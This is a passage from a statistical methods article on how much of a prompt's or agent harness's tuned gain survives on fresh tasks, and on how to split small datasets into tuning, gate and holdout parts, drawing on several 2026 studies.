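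A difference in how the runs were scored would explain both results. The limit on output length or the method of extracting the final answer could have differed between the original and tuned prompts. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh gives the same model's starting accuracy as about 33%. If the original prompt reached that accuracy under the same conditions as the tuned prompts, tuning barely changed accuracy.

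Other figures also suggest inconsistent conditions. Several training scores are 41.7%, which Singh notes is impossible with 30 problems, and the starting score is 33.3% in some runs and 41.7% in others. On a second benchmark, which contains logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts and the original both averaged 79.2%. The 28-point loss is poor evidence of overfitting until someone checks it by running the original and tuned prompts on all 80 arithmetic problems with the same code.

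### Useful choices from 10 to 30 items

Small splits can still lead to better prompts. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BudgetAPO, an optimizer for developers limited to about 250 model runs. It first scores the original prompt on 16 items to estimate the noise, then picks a slice of 10 to 30 items on which to score every candidate. It uses larger slices for noisier tasks, aiming for a standard error of 10 points.

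Liu and colleagues tested the optimizer with five models on seven benchmarks, running each combination three times. Over the 105 runs, the returned prompts beat the original on separate test items by an average of 4.5 points, with a median of 2.5. The optimizer changed the prompt in 91 runs, and 13% of those new prompts scored more than a point below the original.

They also compared each chosen prompt with the other candidates from the same run, on items the search had never used. The chosen prompt led the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points. This shows that choosing by score on a small slice was better than choosing at random, but it doesn't measure the gain over the original prompt.

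Neither result shows how much the scores on the slices were inflated. With a standard error near 10 points, the inflation could easily be larger than the real gain.

Reusing the same slice did not lead to worse choices either. On one model, the average test score was 71.6% with a fixed slice and 70.2% when the optimizer drew a new slice at every step. Nearly all of the difference came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents. The two methods scored almost the same on the other six benchmarks.

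These experiments started from a very weak prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". It doesn't describe the task, so even an instruction about the answer format could help. Average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 73.3% on HotpotQA but only from 63.3% to 64.2% on LiveBenchIF, a test of following instructions. A developer who starts with a carefully written prompt should expect a smaller gain.

The gains were also specific to the task. With one model and five of the benchmarks, a tuned prompt gained an average of 7.1 points on the task it was tuned for and lost 0.3 on the other four. Fu and colleagues describe this kind of loss, although here the other tasks were entirely different from the one used for tuning.

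### What determines how much survives

The most important factor is how much room there is for real improvement. In two of the runs by Mitra and Mahmud, the test gain was larger than the validation gain. A prompt for following instructions gained 14.3 points on 14 validation items and 23.8 on the test set, and one for removing private details gained 23.3 points on validation and 26.3 on test. A small split can reveal improvements of that size, but it cannot reliably distinguish a 2-point improvement from none.

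For candidates written in advance, the formula from Hu and Tang shows how real differences and split size work together. As before, s is the standard deviation of true accuracies, d the share of items on which two candidates disagree and n the number of items. The noise that candidates do not share has a variance of d/(2n). The share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that remains on fresh items is then

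share that survives = s²/(s² + d/(2n)) = n/(n + d/(2s²))

Half the lead survives when the number of items, n, equals d/(2s²). The table gives this n for minor edits, which change 8% of the answers, and major rewrites, which change 30%.

| Spread of true accuracies (s) | Items needed at 8% disagreement | Items needed at 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 400 | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 100 | 375 |
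| 3 points | 44 | 167 |
| 5 points | 16 | 60 |

About half the gain survived in the three runs by Lumer and colleagues, which used 24 validation tasks. If the same formula applied to those runs, about 81% would survive with 100 tasks and 95% with 500. These estimates are rough because the gains are relative to the original prompt and the optimizer wrote each candidate with access to earlier results.

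The number of candidates does not appear in the formula because the winner's real advantage and its luck tend to grow in proportion as the pool gets larger. But the inflation in points still grows, and a real search eventually runs out of useful edits. When Liu and colleagues varied the budget for one model, the test score rose from 64.9% with 100 runs to 67.0% with 150, then stayed between 65.2% and 66.4% up to 400. For another model, the score was flat from 250 runs to 1,000. Once the test score stops improving, any further rise in the tuning score is likely to be luck.

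Noise in the scoring reduces the surviving share by making candidates' scores differ more often. When Lumer and colleagues tried a coarser reward with three levels, the validation gain was 0.150, compared with 0.118 for the finer reward, but the test gains were almost the same, at 0.079 and 0.075. A noisier score should have this effect, though with two runs per version the result is only suggestive.

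## How much of a tuned agent controller's gain survives on fresh tasks

Luck probably accounts for more of the gain from tuning a controller than from tuning a prompt. A controller is code, so a developer or a search program can change almost anything about how the agent works. Benchmarks are also kept small because an agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, which makes each change expensive to test. Terminal-Bench, where an agent works at a command line and automatic tests check the result, has only 89 tasks.

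An agent's results also vary between identical runs. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Measure Then Revise*, ran one unmodified harness 12 times on simulated customer-service conversations. On 63% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Random variation between runs accounted for 31% of the variance in outcomes, and differences in task difficulty accounted for the rest.

A controller can also raise its score just by making more attempts. An agent that solves a task 40% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes one search in which the last three changes mainly raised the number of parallel attempts per question from three to six.

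A gain from extra attempts persists on fresh tasks, unlike an apparent gain from selection bias. But it requires extra computation on every task, and the user could have had it without a new controller. A holdout can't distinguish this gain from one due to a better controller. That requires comparing the new controller with the old one, using the same number of attempts or the same amount of computation for both.

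### Searching and reporting on the same 89 tasks

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to rewrite harnesses. Before each proposal, the agent could read the code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate. A typical search scored about 60 candidates. On Terminal-Bench, the search started from two published harnesses and produced one that solved 76.4% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The better of the two starting harnesses, Terminus-KIRA, had scored 74.7%.

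The search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues disclose this and call the benchmark a "discovery problem", in which the goal is to find a harness that does well on a hard, contested set of tasks. They point out that other teams also tune repeatedly on Terminal-Bench, and that it is so small and expensive that setting tasks aside would have weakened the search.

This defence is sound in some fields. Someone who searches for a faster algorithm wants the algorithm itself, and anyone can check that it works. By the same reasoning, the result supports the claim that an automatic search can match hand-built harnesses on a benchmark that everyone has tuned to. A team that kept a clean holdout would have been at a disadvantage on that leaderboard.

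But the defence doesn't make 76.4% an estimate of accuracy on new command-line tasks, which most users of a coding agent would want. It also doesn't show that the new harness would beat Terminus-KIRA on such tasks. The lead of 1.7 points is one or two tasks. With ten equally good candidates, one run each and a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score on 89 tasks would be about 3 points too high on average, and with 60 candidates nearly 5 points. Terminus-KIRA's score is probably inflated too, but the search started from that harness and could add to any overfitting already in it.

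Lee and colleagues also read the evolved harnesses and searched their code for text copied from the tasks. They argue, reasonably, that hard-coded cases are easier to spot in code than in a model's weights. These checks can catch memorised answers, but not a sensible-looking rule that was selected because it scored well by chance.

Lee and colleagues' other experiments did use separate test data, and the gains persisted. A harness for classifying texts averaged 48.6% on the test sets, 7.7 points above the best hand-built one. The highest score on the search data was 56.7%, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. Another harness retrieves solved examples for mathematics problems, and was chosen from 109 candidates using 250 olympiad problems. On 200 new problems, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points over no retrieval, but by only 1.3 points over a standard keyword search.

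### A held-out test with 34 tasks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) split the 89 tasks of a corrected version of Terminal-Bench into 45 for finding better harnesses, 10 for choosing among them and 34 for the final test. The search method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), rewrites prompts, tools and control code using an analysis of the agent's failures. It started from a minimal harness that offers only a command line.

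Average accuracy across three models on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Each model's accuracy is an average of two runs, so the rise and the fall each amount to about one success, which is worth about 1.5 points. Doubling the search budget for Opus 4.6 did not help.

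Could this test have distinguished a 2-point gain from zero? If run-to-run luck is 31% of the variance, as in the customer-service tasks, two runs of the same harness disagree on about 14% of tasks. Suppose real differences between the old and new harness add another 6%. Averaging two runs halves the first part but not the second, so for one model

standard error of the gain = √((0.06 + 0.14/2)/34) ≈ 6.2 points

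Averaging over three models lowers the standard error to about 3.6 points at best, because all three worked on the same tasks. The 95% range for the average gain then runs from about −7 to +7 points. A true gain of 2 points would reach statistical significance less than 10% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 850 test tasks. With 34 tasks, a true gain would have to be about 10 points to be detected that often.

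The result is therefore good evidence against a large gain, but it hardly helps us judge whether there is a small one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, but a simpler reading is that this search found little improvement of any kind. Severe overfitting should produce a large gain on the tuned tasks, yet when they searched and tested on all 89 tasks, first-attempt accuracy rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Choosing the best of five equally good harnesses could alone add about 2.5 points to the winner's score. The unchanged harness with GPT-5.4 mini also varied between pairs of runs, averaging 59.4% in one and 56.9% in another.

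### The same budget without a new harness

Wang and colleagues' comparison with other uses of the same budget is more convincing. Each method got five attempts per task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models. When the agent could use the benchmark's tests, a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. Without the tests, the agent had to choose one answer.

| Method | Solved at least once, with tests | Final answer correct, without tests |
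|---|---|---|
| One attempt, unchanged harness | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| Five independent attempts | 82.0 | 72.3 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 87.1 | 69.3 |
| Five versions of a harness shared by all tasks | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| Five versions of a harness revised for each task | 85.6 | 71.8 |

During a search for a better shared harness, the agent solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once, over 11 points more than in a single attempt. With the unchanged harness, it solved 82.0% within five attempts. The extra attempts can therefore account for the whole apparent gain, and nothing suggests that the revised harnesses made those attempts more successful.

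Comparing the 82.0% with the evolved harness's first-attempt accuracy of 69.7% would be unfair, though, because the five attempts need tests to identify a correct answer, and a user with a new task often has no tests. A better harness would help on the first attempt. Without tests, five independent attempts gained only 4.1 points.

Rewriting the harness did help in games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent must discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own tools, skills and notes during play. Both versions could take up to 2,000 actions. The adaptive version scored higher on 19 of the 25 games and lower on 4, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game it had misjudged the size of the symbols on the screen. After it wrote a tool to compare them pixel by pixel,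 it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

The agent adapted to each game separately, so these scores don't show whether a harness tuned on some games would work on others. They measure how well an agent copes with an unfamiliar game when rewriting its own harness is part of the pipeline. The limit of 2,000 moves doesn't include the computation spent on writing and running tools. On five longer simulation games, the improvement was smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These are the best scores reached in 12 hours of play, so luck may have raised the scores on both sides of the comparison.

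### Weak starting harnesses leave room for real gains

HarnessOpt-Bench gives the clearest evidence that a search can improve a harness on fresh tasks from the same source. Ursekar and colleagues built it to compare how well language models improve harnesses. They split four existing benchmarks into development, validation and test sets. Terminal-Bench has 17, 36 and 36 tasks in these sets, and OfficeQA, the largest of the four, has 49, 98 and 99.

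The model that rewrites the harness can read the development split's tasks, results and logs, but it sees only the average score on the validation split. It can request up to 100 evaluations on each of these splits, and the total number of task runs on a split can't exceed four times the number of tasks in it. A separate server scores the final harness on the test split, running each task three times, only after the model submits it.

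Over 45 runs with five models, accuracy on the OfficeQA test questions rose from 34% to an average of about 65%. An example from another benchmark shows how an edit can carry over to test questions. The original search tool displayed only the first 512 words of each document, and the new version also showed the passage that best matched the query. One test question asked for the title of a television episode, which appeared deep inside a long blog post. The new harness answered correctly in all three attempts, while the old one failed each time.

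These gains depended heavily on the starting harness. Ursekar and colleagues repeated the experiment from three starting harnesses on two of the benchmarks, with 45 runs from each. The scores below are percentages of test tasks solved, converted from the gains they report.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Stub that cannot answer | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| GAIA | OpenCode, a published agent | 47.5 | 56.1 |
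| GAIA | Working research agent | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Stub that cannot solve tasks | 0.0 | 30.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1 | 34.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0 | 39.2 |

From the strongest starting points, the average gain was only about 1 point. Gains from weak starting points may mostly reproduce improvements that other developers have already made. The standard release of OpenCode, which ran faster than the version in the table, solved 60.7% of the Terminal-Bench test tasks without any tuning.

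This helps reconcile the large gains here with the flat result from Wang and colleagues. Their starting harness was also minimal, but it already solved 63% of the test tasks with much stronger models. They suggest that a command line is enough for most of the tasks those models can solve.

#### Test scores below the best validation score

Validation scores were available for 162 of the 180 runs in the main experiment. In 115 of them, or 71%, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search. If the splits were equally difficult and selection had no effect, this should happen in about half the runs, or 81.

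The excess of 34 runs would be very strong evidence if the runs were independent, but they share only four pairs of splits. For a harness that solves about a third of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 36 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points. If the validation tasks happened to be easier, nearly all the Terminal-Bench runs would score higher on them than on the other split. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the best visible score is optimistic. Scoring each starting harness on both splits would show how much of the gap comes from the splits differing in difficulty.

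Selection alone could plausibly explain the 71%. Suppose a search validates three equally good candidates, and their validation scores and the winner's test score are independent and equally noisy. The test score is the highest of the four in 25% of runs, so it falls below the best validation score in the other 75%. Real candidates are scored on the same validation tasks, which brings the figure closer to 50%.

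In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated how much gain skill optimizers would report from luck alone. These optimizers rewrite a skill, a written procedure that the harness gives the model at the start of each task. From repeated runs, they estimated how likely the original skill was to solve each development task. They then replayed each optimizer's acceptance rule on candidates identical to the original skill.

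On development sets of at most 30 tasks, and only 9 for Terminal-Bench, unchanged candidates showed gains as large as those the optimizers had reported. On test tasks, 16 tuned skills averaged 0.1 points above the original. They also made the agent read about 16% more input text, partly because many of the new rules required it to re-check its work. As in HarnessOpt-Bench, gains were larger from a weak start. Two optimizers that started from a three-word skill gained 18 and 19 points on a set of business tasks, but this only matched their results from the hand-written skill.

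### When the gain holds on one benchmark but not on others

Xia and colleagues tried to make the search less likely to keep edits that scored well by chance. Their method, RRSI, lets a candidate combine at most three or four edits at the start of the search and only one at the end. A language model reads each code change and rejects any that contain names, values or logic specific to the tuning tasks. RRSI also tracks which parts of the harness have brought no recent gain and suggests removing them.

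Before the search, Xia and colleagues rerun the unchanged harness to measure the noise in its score. A candidate cannot replace the current harness if it scores below the best so far by more than this noise. A gain over the current harness that exceeds the noise must still be large enough to justify any extra computation. A candidate whose gain is within the noise needs some other merit, such as a lower cost. In a search on Terminal-Bench, where the noise was about 1.7 points, the program kept a change that gained 3.9 points and rejected a similar one that gained 1.7 points and cost 26% more to run.

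The main comparison used Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, with 120 tasks for tuning and 40 held out. Each final harness was also tested on three other benchmarks of office and professional work. All methods started from the same harness and had the same number of candidates. The table shows the change from the starting harness in points.

| Search method | 120 tuning tasks | 40 held-out tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
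|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +3.9 |

The four earlier methods gained an average of 2.3 points on the tuning tasks and 2.0 on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, Harvey LAB, so almost 90% of the gain survived. These results show little of the overfitting that Xia and colleagues describe. Gains on Harvey LAB are unusually likely to carry over to new tasks, because it checks each task against 20 to 100 separate criteria. One evaluation of the tuning tasks therefore yields about 14,000 verdicts, and the scores vary little between runs.

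The gains mostly vanished on the other benchmarks, which suggests a mismatch between tasks. Meta-Harness produced a harness containing a 730-word working method that closely followed how Harvey LAB grades documents. The method named no task, so a search for copied task names would have missed it. TTHE, which lost the most on the other benchmarks, had added about 8,500 words of instructions, some of which applied only to marked-up versions of documents.

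RRSI's advantage on the other benchmarks seems real, since it gained between 3.5 and 4.7 points on each of the three, and a second search from the same starting point reached almost the same average. In the coding experiment, accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, which the search did not use, rose less, from 82.0% to 83.8%. The published 95% interval for that gain, 1.1 to 4.0 points, looks too narrow, since Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 1.5 points between identical runs on the same benchmark.

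Extra computation could also explain part of these gains. On Harvey LAB, the RRSI harness used 2.42 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the original. Xia and colleagues accept that some of the improvement came from more computation, but they did not test the original harness with a matching number of tokens, so it is unclear how much. A search without the regularizing rules used 3.80 million tokens and gained only 0.6 points on the other benchmarks, so more computation was not enough by itself.

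### Where the rest of the gain goes

A search can also find a good controller and then fail to deliver it, either because it costs too much to run or because another candidate happened to score higher on the tuning tasks. Sah and colleagues separate these losses. They score every candidate on held-out tasks after the search and calculate

delivered gain = best observed gain − loss to budget − loss in selection

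The best observed gain is the largest held-out improvement of any candidate, whatever its cost. The loss to budget is the difference between that gain and the held-out improvement of the best candidate within the cost limit. The loss in selection is the difference in held-out improvement between that candidate and the one the search picked using the tuning tasks.

The controllers in this study decide how much reasoning the model does at each step of a customer-service conversation. A language model writes them as short programs. Each search produced 12 candidates, using 50 tasks for tuning and 65 for the holdout. A controller could use at most twice as many output tokens as the original harness. One method discarded drafts that exceeded this limit and asked for new ones. The other showed the language model where the draft had used tokens and had it revise the draft. The table gives averages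 in percentage points, over six searches for each of the first two rows and three for the last.

| Method and model writing the controller | Best observed | Lost to budget | Lost in selection | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard, GLM-5.3 | 11.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Revise, GLM-5.3 | 12.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Revise, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 7.4 |

With GLM-5.3, both methods found candidates of similar quality, but the ones they finally selected differed by 6.2 points. That difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 13.0 across searches. The tiny selection loss in the second row also looks like luck, because the same method lost 4.4 points in selection with DeepSeek.

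The best observed gain is itself biased upward, because it comes from the highest of 13 noisy held-out scores, counting the original harness. With three attempts at each of 65 tasks, run-to-run variation alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. If all 13 harnesses were equally good, the highest score would be about 3.3 points too high on average. Real differences between harnesses reduce this bias, but some of the gain "lost in selection" probably never existed. The delivered gain doesn't have this bias, because the search chose that controller without using any held-out results.

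Most of the delivered gain of 11.6 points was available without a search. Sah and colleagues gained 9.1 points by setting the original harness to medium reasoning effort on every step, which used 1.64 times the original number of output tokens. The tuned controllers used 1.79 times the original number, and their accuracy of 49.7% was not significantly different from the 48.2% at medium effort. When a search started from the medium-effort harness and could use up to 20% more tokens, the controllers it delivered were on average 1.2 points less accurate than that harness.

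## How to divide a small dataset

Every question a developer saves for the final test leaves one fewer for tuning. Each design below needs more questions than the one before it or divides the dataset into smaller parts.

### One untouched holdout

The simplest design splits the dataset into two parts. The developer tunes on one part in any way they like, freezes the pipeline and runs it once on the other, the holdout. The holdout score is not inflated by lucky selection or memorised answers, however many candidates the developer tried. It still has ordinary sampling error and may not apply to questions from a different source.

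A holdout doesn't improve the tuning itself. The developer still reads failures and picks the winner on the same questions, so a candidate with rules for those questions can beat one that generalizes better. The developer learns from the holdout that the gain was small, but only after the work is finished. If the developer then picks another candidate by its holdout score, the holdout becomes a selection gate rather than a final test.

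### A separate gate

A third part can reduce this problem. The developer reads failures on the first part, uses the second as a gate and saves the third for the final test. *BT-APE* (Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues, 2026) divided its data this way to tune prompts that classify software requirements, with 30% of the items for examples, 30% for the gate and 40% for the test. The model that rewrites the prompt sees four examples at a time, normally two that the current prompt got right and two that it got wrong. The optimizer scores up to 20 new prompts on the gate, and only the winner on the test items. The clinical-notes study described earlier used data in the same three roles.

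The gate removes many rules that work only on the questions that inspired them, but repeated use inflates its scores, so the third part is still necessary. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for agents that rewrite other agents, gives an example. Accuracy on 60 math validation problems rose from 78% to 92%, with no matching rise on the 486 test problems. The starting agent averaged 87% in the paper's main results, so its first validation score was probably unlucky and part of the rise was a return to its usual accuracy.

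#### How often to consult the gate

In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tuned harnesses for agents that call software tools, and compared using the gate throughout a search with using it only at the end. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls over several turns, each search had 100 repair cases (whose failures the optimizer could read), 100 gate cases and 600 scorecard cases for the final test. On two customer-service benchmarks with 114 tasks each, the three parts had 20, 20 and 74 tasks. They redrew the parts for each of four random seeds and ran each search up to four times per seed.

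The paper's own optimizer, PRISM, normally scores its candidates on the gate in each of ten rounds. A second version used the gate only once, to accept or reject the final harness. The table shows the average gain on the scorecard over the original harness, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Benchmark | Gate cases | Gate used every round | Gate used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 100 | 14.2 (11.7 to 16.7) | 10.7 (7.1 to 14.3) |
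| Retail service | 20 | 14.9 (8.4 to 19.9) | 12.9 (7.3 to 18.5) |
| Telecom service | 20 | 10.1 (7.4 to 12.8) | 1.4 (−2.4 to 4.4) |

Using the gate often did not visibly harm the final harness and may have improved it. That makes sense, because every round of the search could be judged on cases whose failures had not inspired the edits. However, the intervals overlap on the first two benchmarks. The large difference on Telecom is also uncertain, because a task there counts as solved only if all four attempts succeed, and the researchers combined the attempts differently for the two versions.

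The gate score still cannot replace a final test. Zhao and colleagues do not report how far gate scores exceeded scorecard scores, but the formula for equally good candidates gives a rough estimate. PRISM creates about 30 candidates per search. At an accuracy near 50% and a correlation of 0.8, the best of 30 would score about 5 points too high on 100 gate cases and about 10 points too high on 20.

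A gate of 20 tasks also gives little protection against bad edits. One of the other optimizers in the study accepts an edit whenever the gate score rises, which takes only one extra success. On BFCL, with 100 gate cases, all its runs improved the harness. On Retail, only 58% did, and on the worst of the four divisions its harnesses lost an average of 13.5 points. This optimizer could freely change the code around the tools, which may be part of the reason, but a version that could edit only the prompt lost just as much on its worst division.

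Splitting the dataset several times shows how much a result can depend on a single split. PRISM's gain on Retail averaged 14.9 points but was only 5.4 on the weakest split. Any two test sets of 74 tasks drawn from the same 114 share at least 34, so gains might vary even more across test sets with no tasks in common. Repeated splitting works only for automatic tuning, because a developer who has read the questions cannot start each search from scratch as a program can.

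The names of the parts can be misleading. The gate is called "holdout" in PRISM's code, and Zadenoori and colleagues call theirs a "held-out validation split". Both papers also keep a real holdout, but readers who see either name elsewhere should check whether the search used scores from that part.

### A new pilot split for each round

The developer in the running example moves to 50 new questions after each round of tuning. The first score on split 2, before any further edits, is a fair estimate of the accuracy of the version tuned on split 1, because lucky gains on the old questions do not carry over. The developer can therefore check progress at each move without extra evaluation runs. Within each round, tuning still inflates the score.

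Smaller splits, however, lead to worse decisions. Suppose an edit changes 8% of the answers and truly raises accuracy by 2 points. A developer who keeps every edit that raises the score would keep this one about 60% of the time with 50 questions and 76% with 150. They would keep a useless edit 40% of the time with 50 questions and 44% with 150. A single pilot split of 150 therefore separates good edits from useless ones better, while three splits of 50 show more clearly whether the pipeline is really improving.

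There is little direct evidence on whether it is better to tune on one fixed split or on several fresh ones. Liu and colleagues drew a new slice of items at every step and got prompts no better than those tuned on a fixed slice. Zhao and colleagues gave each search a different batch of failures, to imitate a team that receives new reports every week, but they never took a tuned harness and tuned it again on a second batch. Two larger pilot splits seem a sensible compromise when the developer reads the failures by hand, because memorised rules are then the main danger.

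### Keeping related questions together

All these designs can fail if related questions fall on both sides of a split. Suppose the 250 questions come from 50 documents, with five questions about each. If the developer picks 100 holdout questions at random, about 98% of them will share a document with at least one pilot question. A rule written after reading a document can then help with the holdout questions about it, and the holdout score will overestimate performance on new documents.

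The remedy is to put each document entirely in one part, as Lumer and colleagues did with topics. Notes about the same patient, paraphrases of the same question and bugs from the same software project should also stay together.

Grouping makes the accuracy estimate less precise because the 100 holdout questions now cover 20 documents instead of about 46. If answers about the same document have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error at 70% accuracy rises from about 5.3 to 6.1 points. Grouping also cannot help with unrecorded similarities, such as two documents copied from the same template.

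Whether to group questions by document depends on which documents the pipeline will be used on. If it will answer new questions about the same 50 documents, a random split of the questions gives the right estimate, and separating the documents would make the test harder than the real task. If users will bring their own documents, the developer should keep all questions about a document in the same split.

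### How large the holdout must be

The size of the test split depends on what the developer wants to show. For a single accuracy figure, 100 questions give a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points. To show an improvement, the developer should run the original and tuned pipelines on the same questions, so that questions both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison.

Let a be the share of questions that the tuned pipeline fixes and b the share that it breaks. The true gain is g = a − b, and the share of questions whose outcome changes is d = a + b. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference in score, with a mean of g and a variance of d − g². With n questions,

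standard error of the gain = √((d − g²)/n)

At the usual 5% level, a gain is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true gain were exactly that large, the measured gain would fall short half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So g has to be 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

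n = 7.85 × (d − g²)/g²

If tuning changes the outcome on 15% of the questions and raises accuracy by 5 points, the tuned pipeline fixes 10% of the questions and breaks 5%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1475/0.0025, or about 460 questions. If the developer instead scored the two pipelines on separate sets of questions, each set would need about 1,300.

The same formula gives the smallest gain that a holdout can detect 80% of the time. The table shows it in percentage points.

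| Holdout questions | 8% of outcomes change | 15% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| 250 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

A holdout of 50 can therefore confirm only very large improvements. When 15% of outcomes change, the gain cannot exceed 15 points, so a 14-point gain means that almost every change is a fix. The normal approximation is poor in such cases, but an exact test gives a similar answer. It requires at least six fixes to confirm an improvement, and six are enough only if nothing breaks. A pipeline that fixes 15% of questions and breaks none would pass this test on 50 questions 78% of the time. One that fixes 8% and breaks none would pass only 21% of the time.

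By this standard, the smallest gain detectable in one search is about 4.4 points on the 600 BFCL scorecard cases and about 12 points on the 74 customer-service tasks. Running both pipelines repeatedly can lower these limits by averaging out random variation in the answers, but it is not a substitute for more questions.

### When there are only a few dozen items

Some datasets have too few items to divide into three useful parts. Ursekar and colleagues had this problem with several benchmarks and left out a different part each time. For GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, they kept 100 for the final test and used the other 98 both for tuning and for choosing the best version. They thought dividing the 98 again would leave too few questions from each area of science, so they accepted the risk of choosing an overfitted version.

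For GAIA, they instead did without a separate final test set, using 50 questions for tuning and 87 for both selection and the reported scores. The official test set is private, and they argue that splitting the 137 suitable questions into sets of 40, 47 and 50 would let single questions dominate the scores.

The GPQA design is better for anyone who needs an unbiased accuracy estimate. Without a gate, the developer may pick a worse candidate, but the test still measures that candidate fairly. In the GAIA design, selection bias inflates the reported score.

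That bias may matter little if the gain is large. The best method in *VeRO* raised accuracy on GAIA from 7% to 26%. If a search chose among eight equally good candidates whose scores had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8, the winning score would be about 3 to 5 points too high, so most of the 19-point gain would remain. Another method raised accuracy from 7% to 13%, and selection could account for roughly half of that 6-point gain. For a pipeline with 26% accuracy, the typical error would be between 5.6 and 6.7 points on the 87 reused questions and 6.2 points on 50 clean ones. The reused questions therefore give an estimate that is about as accurate but tends to be too high.

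On Terminal-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues used all 89 tasks for both tuning and reporting, citing the benchmark's small size and lack of ready-made splits. Their best harness solved 33 tasks, up from 27, with 12 new successes and 6 new failures. If the harness made no real difference, the 18 changed results would still divide at least this unevenly 24% of the time, even before allowing for selection. Because the evidence of a gain is so weak, the missing holdout matters more here than it does on GAIA.

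#### Skipping the holdout below 20 cases

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that tunes prompts for reviewing contracts and checking legal compliance. Most of the system's test suites have fewer than 20 cases, and it uses no holdout for those. It relies on automatic checks of each edit and on a language model that judges whether a new rule would apply to unseen cases.

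The system holds out 19 of the 100 cases in the largest suite. After tuning, the pass rate was 11.1 points higher on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points higher on the holdout. The holdout gain is a net gain of two cases. If the new prompt were no better and changed 15% of outcomes at random, it would gain two or more cases about 18% of the time. Wahi considers it unlikely that such similar gains are a coincidence, but the similarity adds little evidence that the prompt improved, because one case more or less would have made the holdout gain 15.8 or 5.3 points.

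The system also measured the holdout pass rate after every round to detect overfitting. This probably caused little bias, because the rule for keeping an edit used only the training cases. However, if anyone stopped or changed the tuning because of a warning, the 19 holdout cases influenced which version was selected.

Skipping the holdout is reasonable in a suite of 18 cases. A holdout of five can never show a significant improvement, because even if all five cases went from failing to passing, the p-value would be 0.06. It could reveal a collapse, but the training cases would usually reveal that too. The cases are more useful for tuning, as long as nobody presents the resulting score as accuracy on new cases.

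Wahi also gives an example of how misleading such a score can be. A prompt for rating code quality produced ratings that exactly matched the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 software directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If its results on the first 15 stayed the same, its ratings matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not be the only cause of the drop, because the reference ratings came from engineers for the 15 directories and from a language model for the rest.

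#### Collecting new items

The developer can also tune on all the existing items, freeze the pipeline and then collect new items for the test. This keeps the test items out of tuning without holding back any existing ones. In some settings new items arrive anyway. The labels in Wahi's compliance suites come from people who review contracts as part of their normal work, so a team like that could wait for more reviews.

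New items help only if they resemble the ones the pipeline will receive in use. User complaints are a poor source because they are mostly failures, so the developer should take a random sample of all requests. New items can be harder than the old ones, as Recht and colleagues found when they rebuilt image test sets. The developer should therefore run both the original and the tuned pipeline on the new items, and compare the gain from tuning with the gain on the old items.

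For very small datasets, it is usually best to collect more questions if labels are affordable. Fifty new questions are too few to confirm a 5-point gain but enough to check whether a 20-point gain is real. If new labels are too expensive, the GPQA design is the next best choice for a dataset of 100 or 200 items. With fewer than 20 items, the developer can only tune on them and wait for more data. Automatic searches can also use nested cross-validation, which rotates items between tuning and testing, but this doesn't work for manual tuning because a person remembers the questions they have already read.

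### Keeping the holdout untouched

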